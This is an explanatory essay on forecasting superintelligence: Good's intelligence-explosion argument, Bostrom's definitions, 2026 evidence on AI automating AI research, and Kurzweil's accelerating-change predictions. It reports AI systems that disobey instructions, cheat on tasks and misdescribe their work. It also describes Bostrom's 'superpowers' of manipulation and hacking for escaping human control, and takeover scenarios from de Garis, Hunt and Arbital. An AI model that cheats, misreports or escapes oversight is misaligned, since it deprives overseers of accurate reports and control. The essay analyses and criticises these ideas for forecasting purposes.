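# Predicting what a superintelligence could do after an intelligence explosion

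## What superintelligence and the intelligence explosion are

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that AI systems cause by improving their successors. A machine that is good at AI research helps build a better machine, which is also better at AI research, and the process repeats. Many people expect this to lead to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond that of humans. But either could happen without the other, since engineers might reach superintelligence through decades of steady work, and an explosion might stop before reaching it.

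*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing among the possible benefits of such machines, and human extinction among the possible harms. Its twenty-two authors come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so these are not fringe claims. They remain unproven, and the argument behind them is sixty years old.

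### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His version takes only a few lines. Spread over separate steps, with one that he left unstated (step 4), it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
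2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better at designing machines than any person is.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. A better designer than people could therefore design something better than that machine.
5. The new machine is a better designer again, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to its successor, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Some collections of quotations leave out that condition.

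Step 3 follows from the definition and step 2. Step 4 is less certain because it assumes that people built the first machine by being good designers. If they instead copied a human brain in detail without understanding why it works, a machine that outperformed every human engineer might still be unable to improve on its own design. This probably would not have worried Good, since he thought the builders would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

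The larger gap is in step 5, because "better" can mean only a little better. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an ability scale, its successor scores 110, the next 115, and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine improves on its maker, as Good's argument requires, but none ever reaches 120. The argument also doesn't specify how long each generation takes to build. If each takes ten years, the machines may become much more capable without anything that could be called an explosion. Good therefore needs two more premises to justify "unquestionably", one about the size of the gains and one about the time each generation takes. Modern estimates of speed are attempts to supply them.

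Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. For this to begin, AI systems only have to take over AI research, not surpass every person at everything. AI research may be easier to automate than most jobs because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

In the loop they describe, AI systems that get better and faster at research amount to a larger research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. A frontier company today employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, a single company's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions. Older technologies have had similar loops, such as better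 chips running better chip-design software. AI may differ in how much of the work of making its successor it does itself.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning better algorithms, data and code, because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas a new chip may need years of manufacturing and construction. Even in software, the gains in step 5 might shrink or each generation might take longer, for several reasons. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more, however capable the human or AI researchers are. They think the loop could overcome these obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed.

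### What counts as superintelligence

Good's word "ultraintelligent" fell out of use. The usual definition today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, which counts an intellect as superintelligent if its cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition and calls it tentative.

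This definition is a little weaker than Good's. "Virtually all" allows for a few domains in which people match the superintelligence, whereas Good required the machine to surpass people in every domain. The intellect can be of any kind, including one that is not a computer. Only its performance matters, so it need not be conscious or think anything like a person. "Greatly" is not quantified, which makes it hard to say whether a particular system qualifies.

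Müller and Bostrom faced this problem when they surveyed AI experts and needed questions that people could answer. For the stage before superintelligence, they asked about a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should have explained "most". For superintelligence, they asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. This differs slightly from Bostrom's definition because professions include some tasks that are not cognitive.

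Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in mathematics, or in attacking and defending computer networks, long before it becomes superhuman in general. Such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but might still be able to do a great deal.

Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, so the definition does not specify what the machine can do. A superintelligence would by definition be much better at chemistry than any chemist, but it might still be unable to make a particular molecule, because the molecule may be impossible. Any claim that a superintelligence could do a specific thing therefore needs a further argument.

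People use the word "singularity" for three ideas, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has sorted into separate schools. One is Good's intelligence explosion. Another is accelerating change, the thesis that technology as a whole speeds up along smooth curves that one can extrapolate. The third is the event-horizon thesis, from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, that nobody can predict the future after minds smarter than human ones exist. The last two have nearly opposite implications for forecasting, and accepting Good's argument does not by itself require accepting either.

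### Four things a forecast may be about

Forecasts about superintelligence answer at least four different questions:

- When will a given capability arrive?
- How fast will ability grow, and how far?
- What results will the system be able to achieve?
- Which particular actions will it take?

Suppose a teenager is learning to drive. Her parents know to within a month or so when she will get her licence, because she has booked the test and her instructor thinks she is ready. They don't know whether she will be a superb driver within a year or a nervous one for life. Ten years later, a friend who has seen her drive is confident that she will get them both to her grandmother's house by lunch, even though he doesn't know when she learned or how quickly she improved. He can't predict which lane she will be in at the second roundabout, or what she will do if the main road is shut. Someone who writes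 out every turn for her, and knows she will follow the list exactly, can predict her actions but not whether she will arrive, because the list may lead to a closed road.

Müller and Bostrom asked some of these questions separately in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave even odds that a machine able to do most human professions would arrive by 2040. The median estimate for growth was a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of that machine, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom also asked about results, but only how good or bad the long-run impact on humanity would be, not what the machine could or would do.

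People can agree on one of these and disagree on another, as two groups in the survey did. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2048 as their median date for even odds, and a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. But on average, the conference participants gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 18%, while the most-cited researchers gave it 8%. Only 43 of the conference participants and 29 of the researchers replied, so I would not rely on the exact size of the gap.

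A lot of bad reasoning about superintelligence comes from confusing one question with another. Evidence that AI research has doubled in speed is about growth, so it doesn't show that machines will soon be able to build anything. Similarly, even if no one can know what a mind smarter than ours would do, we may still be able to say what it could achieve. A passenger whose friend is driving him to lunch can't predict her lanes and turns, but he knows they are going to lunch.

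### Where the automation of AI research stands

Most of the evidence from late 2026 is about growth in how much AI research and development AI systems can do. In 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, according to Chan and colleagues, and by September 2026 they could complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that the systems finished on their own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes Claude as the one that "leads" this work. The figures about Anthropic are the company's own.

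The systems still have obvious weaknesses. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misdescribe what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains from automation had not reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. They relied on work by Tom Cunningham and colleagues on self-sustaining acceleration. This is the condition in which AI alone can keep progress accelerating, with no growth in human labour, training compute (the computing power used to make a model) or any other outside input.

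In November the nonprofit evaluator METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending eleven weeks on internal data and interviews. Its main finding, which The Indian Express quotes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

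The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

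Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. Staff may overrate the help they get, the work that AI speeds up may not be the work that was holding progress back, or both. Either way, individual productivity is a poor measure of the pace of AI progress. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

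Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic based its determination on its overall pace of progress and on what it expected future models to do, not on what current models had already shown. The filing does not name those future models or give dates for them. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

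This does not show that the explosion has begun, because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and a company can double its pace while still depending on more people and more computing power every year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but training compute could still have been growing at its usual rate, and 80,000 Hours, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic is using more computing power than before. Chan and colleagues' threshold depends on whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and computing power stopped growing, and neither METR's estimate nor Anthropic's filing settles that. METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months and saw no significant ones, but its view of them changed several times as more detailed information came in, and it says it is not confident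 in its current view.

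## Turning "godlike" into claims that can be checked

People have compared superintelligence to a god for decades. The comparison is hard to check because "godlike" can mean at least four things: that the machine's work would look miraculous to us, that it would know or be able to do everything, that we could not understand it, or that nobody could resist it. None of these implies the others. For example, most people can't understand why a chess program chose its move, but they can still switch it off.

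### What writers have meant by the word

The mildest use of "godlike" means only that we would be amazed. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic" (known as his third law). A medieval monk would probably have thought a mobile phone miraculous, and a superintelligence's inventions might seem the same way to us.

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Financial Times that his company's one real product was "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase The Decoder used in its headline, *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"*. In the same interview he said he couldn't tell exactly what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 didn't, so he was not forecasting any particular ability.

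Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes a 2025 essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who wrote that Altman seems determined to bear the burden of creating "God-like intelligence". Altman's own statements that year were more guarded. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that in January he complained that the online hype about OpenAI was out of control. The Digital Insider's *Sam Altman, OpenAI* quotes him as saying that we don't know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go, but are about to find out.

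In a stronger sense, "godlike" means that the machine would have no limits. *Political Intelligence*, Reason's review of one of Vernor Vinge's novels, calls the world after the Singularity a "nothing-is-impossible universe". Vinge himself described great but limited abilities. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times your capabilities, who could grant your every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He wrote that such creatures would fill the universe with "benevolent gods".

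Vinge's fiction is more about minds that people can't understand. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds called Powers live in an outer region of the galaxy, the Transcend. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes this region as unknowable and says intelligence there "tends towards the godlike". According to *A Finite Future* (2011), Vinge divided the galaxy into regions with different physical rules and kept the Powers in one of them because there would be no more stories to tell if everyone disappeared into a Singularity.

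Vinge's 1993 essay also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". According to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, Dyson thought nobody could say definitively what a mind filling the universe would choose to do, because the question was theological rather than scientific.

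Other writers use "godlike" to mean that nobody could resist the machine. In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would fight a war over whether to build "godlike, massively intelligent machines", which he called artilects, short for artificial intellects. Setting out the case against building them, he wrote that they might come to see people as pests and decide to wipe us out, which "would be easy for them". More recently, The Week's *The god in the machine* quoted the neuroscience researcher Tamlyn Hunt, who expects AI "gods" to anticipate and neutralize any defence we try to build into them.

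A single writer can shift between meanings within a page. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay for the Financial Times, the investor Ian Hogarth writes that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. He then says that the acronym doesn't capture how enormous AGI would be, so he will call it "God-like AI". By the end of that paragraph, he describes it as something that could be beyond our control or understanding. A machine that can do any task a person can is not necessarily beyond human control, so Hogarth needs a separate argument for that claim.

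### Bostrom's forms and superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book has more useful terms, which describe superintelligence by what it would be good at. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, summarises his three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't.

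Speed is the easiest advantage to picture. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every minute the masters experienced, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan an escape. Speed would help less in a laboratory. If a cell culture takes a day to grow, the wait would feel like 2,700 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

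Vinge thought speed was the less important kind of superiority. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. If it wouldn't, some problems need a better mind rather than more time.

The company that Chan and colleagues describe, with the equivalent of millions of AI researchers, would be closest to a collective superintelligence. How much it could achieve would depend on how well the work can be divided among them. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times the normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

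Scientific work may also be hard to divide among many researchers. In the discussion under Grace's notes, Phil Goetz claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Goetz had not published his analysis, so the figures are weak evidence. But if either explanation is even partly right, adding a million researchers would not increase the number of discoveries proportionally.

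Bostrom argues that each form could eventually build the other two. He calls the tasks a form can do by itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes the tasks it could do by first building something else, so all three forms would have the same indirect reach. This claim has no time limit, so it doesn't help much with a forecast that has a deadline. If a fast mind needs fifty years to invent a better kind of mind, a forecast for next year shouldn't include what the better mind could do.

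Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers", abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series of notes, explains what most of them would be for:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
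- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and also for escaping control
- technology research, for military purposes among others
- economic productivity, which could bring in money.

An AI might have one of these abilities without the others, though it could perhaps use that one to gain them. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might give itself social skills. Some members of the reading group thought this made intelligence amplification by far the most important ability. One replied that an exceptionally persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it instead.

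Bostrom expects such abilities to bring extreme power, by analogy with our own species. Slightly better mental faculties put humans in charge of the planet, so much better faculties should do far more. *Superintelligence 8* notes that the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the claim about humans. A member of the group asked whether people owe their success to general intelligence or to the narrower ability to store and pass on what others have learned. If it is the narrower ability, being cleverer than us might bring a machine less power than the analogy suggests. AI systems might also do well because they can copy what they know to one another, but that would need a separate argument.

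*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom pays too little attention to what intelligence is. His list of superpowers partly avoids this problem, because people don't need to agree on a theory of intelligence to ask whether a system could break into a bank's computers. But "superpower" is still vague, since a system might be able to break into a small bank in a month and fail against a large one that was expecting the attack.

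### How to restate a claim

A claim about a godlike machine becomes much easier to judge once it answers five questions:

- What is the task, and what would count as success?
- What does the machine have to work with, such as computers, money, equipment and access to people?
- How long does it have?
- Who or what is trying to stop it?
- How well would the best people do in the same position?

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000". This sentence is a good one for practising how to turn a vague claim into one that can be checked.

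The task is unclear, because "eat" could mean owning every share, taking most of the profits from trading, or just getting very rich. A fairly modest reading is that the AI ends the month with $1 trillion, which is less than 1% of the value of the world's shares. It should also succeed in most attempts, because a single success could be luck.

The AI has $1,000, but it's unclear from the sentence whether it may also borrow money or break into an exchange's computers. If it may break in, the claim is really about hacking. We'll assume it has only an ordinary brokerage account and public information.

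To turn $1,000 into $1 trillion in a month of about 21 trading days, the AI has to multiply its money by about 2.7 every trading day. Its opponents are the other traders, the broker, the exchange and the regulators, any of whom may refuse to keep dealing with a trader who wins this much. The human comparison is the staff of the world's best trading firm, given the same $1,000 and the same month. They would not come close, so this is a claim about superhuman ability.

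The restated claim is that an AI with $1,000, an ordinary brokerage account and public information could usually reach $1 trillion within 21 trading days, even if everyone else is free to stop trading with it, and that no human team could do the same. Readers can check this claim one piece at a time. If the money grows at a constant daily rate, the AI should have $1 million after seven days and $1 billion after fourteen, and it has to make more than $600 billion on the last day.

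The last day is the hardest to believe, because a trader can't win more than the people on the other side are able and willing to risk, however well the AI predicts prices. The first seven days don't run into this limit, since plenty of people can afford to lose $1 million between them. Whether anyone could predict prices well enough to win that much so quickly is an open question, but testing it would cost only $1,000.

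The words "sufficiently powerful" need replacing too. If an AI tried this and finished the month with $900, a defender of the original sentence could say the AI wasn't powerful enough. A testable claim has to describe the AI by something other than its success at the task, such as an ability to forecast company profits better than any human analyst. Arbital does say "might", though, and offers the sentence as an illustration.

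According to the same sentence, such an AI might defeat the world's combined military forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The claim includes a piece of equipment and the opposition, but not what counts as winning, how long the whole conflict lasts, or what a human team could do with the same equipment. De Garis's remark that it would be easy to exterminate us answers only the first of the five questions.

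### Two common mistakes

A superintelligence could amaze us and still have limits, though some people assume that anything so amazing would have none. Arbital mentions an 11th-century person who sees the blueprint for a modern air conditioner and doesn't recognise what it is for. A working one would amaze him, but it would stop without electricity and could cool a room only by heating the air outside. His amazement depends mostly on what he has seen before, so it is a poor guide to the machine's limits.

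De Garis makes a similar leap with numbers. He estimates that the human brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>4</sup> connections each, and that each connection carries about 10 bits a second, which gives 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. An artilect the size of an asteroid, storing one bit on each atom, could process 10<sup>52</sup> bits a second, or 10<sup>36</sup> times as many. He concludes that if engineers used neuroscience to make such a machine intelligent, it could be "truly godlike, massively intelligent and immortal".

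Earlier in the same paper, he writes that the best supercomputers already come close to the brain's bit rate but are nowhere near intelligent by human standards. So by his account a high bit rate isn't enough for intelligence, and his argument depends mostly on the knowledge from neuroscience. Even with that knowledge, the calculation gives no reason to think the machine would be immortal.

A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* thinks a singularity is very likely, but is wary of the belief that more calculation will bring a proportional increase in knowledge and power. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. They argue that even unlimited thinking ability would not let it interact with the world without limits.

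It is also a mistake to conclude that nothing would stop a superintelligence just because you can't think of a way to stop it. Hunt's prediction about "any" defence goes further, because it covers defences that nobody has thought of and so nobody can have examined.

A 10th-century scholar asked what people might be able to do a thousand years later couldn't have ruled out a journey to the Moon or a potion that makes people live for ever. People made the journey in the 20th century, but nobody has made the potion. The scholar would have been equally ignorant about both, so his ignorance gave him no reason to expect either. Arbital draws a more careful conclusion from a similar example, which is that when we don't know all the rules of a domain, we may be unable to set a low upper limit on what an AI could achieve there. This is a good reason not to declare a feat impossible just because nobody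 can see how to do it, but it isn't a reason to believe that the AI could do it.

### The objection that this is theology

Some scholars of religion think that talk of godlike machines brings theology into what looks like science. According to the encyclopedia article *Hugo de Garis*, the religious studies professor Robert Geraci describes de Garis's war as a religious apocalyptic scenario. That description is understandable, since de Garis calls the movement to build artilects a "scientist's religion" and expects its members to feel that they are building gods. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how ordinary people talk about AI in religious terms, such as by claiming online that the algorithm has blessed them.

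*Ways to think about AGI* (2024) makes a related criticism about method, comparing many conversations about AGI to theologians' attempts to work out the nature of God from first principles. It mentions Anselm, the medieval philosopher who tried to prove that God exists from a definition of God. The phrase "sufficiently powerful" carries the same risk, because it can make the AI's success true by definition. O'Sullivan objects on political grounds. He points out that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and he worries that if the public accepts its arrival as inevitable, a small group of technologists will decide everyone's future.

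The usual reply is that the soundness of an argument about capability doesn't depend on the word "godlike". A belief can resemble a religious one, or suit the people who spread it, and still be true. Arbital makes much the same point about "intelligent". If a program is building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star to collect its energy, it doesn't much matter whether a philosopher calls the program intelligent.

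This reply works for the stock-market claim, which doesn't mention gods, but it works less well for de Garis. One reader who commented on Hogarth's essay defended "God-like" as shorthand for properties that people traditionally associate with gods. But those properties come as a set, so a writer who has argued for one can seem to have argued for all. De Garis argued for a very high bit rate, and by using the word "godlike" he could add immortality and an easy victory over the human race. Without the word, he would have to explain what the artilects would use to defeat us, how long it would take, and why nobody could stop them.

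## Telling accelerating change from an intelligence explosion

Predicting that something will happen by a certain date requires assumptions about how fast technology grows, and most people who make such predictions about AI rely on one of two models. In the accelerating change model, technology as a whole speeds up along a smooth curve, and smarter-than-human machines are one of the results. In the intelligence explosion model, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so the old curve can no longer be used to predict when things will happen. People often mix the two models, which can produce an exact date for something that neither model can date.

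### Yudkowsky's three schools

For each of the three schools mentioned earlier, Yudkowsky (2007) separated a modest core claim from a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that people underestimate future change, because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives, but technology helps to produce more technology. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the advocates.

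The event-horizon school, which he associates with Vinge, starts from the observation that human brains have produced all progress so far. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on those brains, with results stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman minds exist is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do.

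Good's intelligence explosion is the third school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more, the process dies out after about ten in total, counting the first, whereas at 1.1 it keeps growing until something else stops it. Yudkowsky, who counted himself in this school, expected physical limits to stop it only after it had produced superintelligence.

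The core claims support each other, so it is easy to believe all of them at once. If change is accelerating, smarter-than-human minds may come sooner than most people expect. If those minds improve their own design, change accelerates further. A world with such minds would certainly be strange.

The strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2045 and a forecaster simply continues the trend. He counts 27 doublings over the next 54 years, so he predicts that a chip in 2099 will have about 130 million times as many transistors as one in 2045.

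Someone who holds the strong event-horizon claim would object that he is trying to predict what minds smarter than his own will do, and that, for all he knows, they will stop using transistors in 2046.

Someone who holds the strong explosion claim would object to the two-year doubling time because it reflects how fast human engineers work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the chip designers are programs running on the chips. Each doubling of chip speed makes them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, all 27 take just under four, and the forecaster's chip arrives in 2049. Real chip factories would make this much slower, but the forecaster's own date assumes that the designers never speed up.

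The two objections also conflict. If the future is absolutely unpredictable once smarter minds exist, nobody can predict that those minds will improve themselves until they reach superintelligence.

You can't tell from the word "singularity" which of these someone means. Yudkowsky gives the event-horizon thesis as the original meaning because Vinge coined the word, but there is an older use. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of accelerating progress and the "appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", which sounds at least as much like accelerating change as like the event-horizon thesis. According to AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers now seldom use the term.

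### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) makes the most detailed case for accelerating change. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which the products of each stage help to make the next. A single method, such as building computers from vacuum tubes, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Engineers then turn to another method, and overall growth continues. He counts five methods in computing since the US census of 1890. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019 while overall growth continued.

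His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but the points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the growth was doubly exponential, meaning that the rate of growth grows exponentially.

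Kurzweil explains this with a small model in which better computers help people learn how to build computers. If they help in proportion to their power, the result is ordinary exponential growth. He gets the second exponential by adding that spending on computing is growing exponentially too. In his prose the extra spending is a response to better computers, but in his equations it depends only on the date, so the second exponential comes from spending and not from computers improving computers.

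(The last formula he prints contains a slip. It simplifies to an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential. Solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential.)

He then estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. His curve implies that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. He points out that the brain estimate doesn't need to be accurate, because if computing doubles every year, an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only ten years.

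The same feature makes the curve risky to extend. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century predicts that $1,000 will buy more than 10<sup>57</sup> calculations per second in 2099. De Garis expected about 10<sup>52</sup> bits per second from a computer the size of an asteroid. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets limits. In 2001 he thought computing would not come near them this century, but by 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century.

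He also accepts that a machine with the brain's computing power still needs the right software. He hoped to get that software by copying the brain's design, perhaps with robots the size of blood cells that would scan the brain from inside by about 2030. So the date when a machine becomes intelligent doesn't follow from the computing curve alone.

Kurzweil has often named 2029 as the year by which AI will match people at every task, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, and he calls this the Singularity. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, but told Science Friday that AI would probably match people before 2029.

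The predicted events are less settled than the dates. The interviewer on Science Friday described the 2029 prediction as an AI passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. That is far easier than doing everything a person can do. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, quotes Kurzweil as expecting intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045, a thousandth of the billionfold figure. If intelligence doubled every year, that difference would move the date by about ten years, yet both figures are for 2045.

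Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. He also insisted that growth rates would remain finite, though large enough to look infinite to people today.

### How his dated predictions have scored

Kurzweil deserves credit for putting dates on his predictions, which lets other people check them. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

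Kurzweil counted 147 of his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, for a claimed success rate of 86%. His earlier count covered only 108 predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he marked 89 of those entirely correct, and describes the scoring as difficult and contentious.

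Outsiders have rated the predictions much lower. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark them. Nine assessors rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A separately recruited group of volunteers gave 30% and 57%.

The predictions for 2019 did worse. Assessors rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people think the caller was in the room.

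The lowest score is from Dan Luu, who checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate. Armstrong used a different list, so the gap between 7% and 42% doesn't measure how much their strictness differed.

Much of the disagreement is about wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as true because people wore small music players as pins, while a stricter reader would want a computer built into a shirt. Scores also depend on whether a sentence is split into separate predictions. One assessor split a sentence about roads, marking it false that intelligent roads were in use and true that local roads were still mostly conventional. If the sentence had counted as one prediction, Kurzweil would have lost the point for local roads.

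It is also hard to know what a good score would be. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance because the predictions were so specific. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody had asked other well-informed people in 1999 to predict the same things, so there is no score to compare Kurzweil's with.

I think this record counts only partly against the strong claim of accelerating change. Kurzweil says that his law covers the price, performance and capacity of information technology, and that nobody can predict which project or company will succeed. Most of the scored predictions are about what people would own and do, and a forecaster can be right about the price of computing but wrong about phone calls. But someone who wants to know what machines will be able to do needs predictions like the one about phone calls, and the curve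 hasn't helped much with those.

Luu also doubts some of the curves. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the rise at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil later moved the date for passing a year per year to 2029. Luu adds that one of the graphs of computer hardware bends upward largely because of a single data point from before silicon chips, and that chip engineers knew at the time that their recent burst of speed wouldn't last.

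### Accelerating growth without AI

Economic growth accelerated long before AI existed, so an accelerating curve doesn't show that AI is improving itself. The economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into three successive growth modes, which are hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the economy grows at a roughly steady percentage rate, and that rate is much higher than in the mode before.

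The whole sequence accelerates in jumps, which makes it hard to predict dates by extrapolating a curve. Suppose an economy has long doubled every thousand years and then starts to double every fifteen years. A forecaster just before the change would have seen a smooth curve with no sign of the coming jump.

Past jumps may still be a reason to expect another. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding cites Hanson for this view but doubts it because of recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware. Hanson and Yudkowsky have debated what the next jump would look like. According to AISafety.info, both expect very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky argued that it would come as a sudden leap by an AI improving itself in one place, while Hanson argued that it would be more gradual and spread across the economy.

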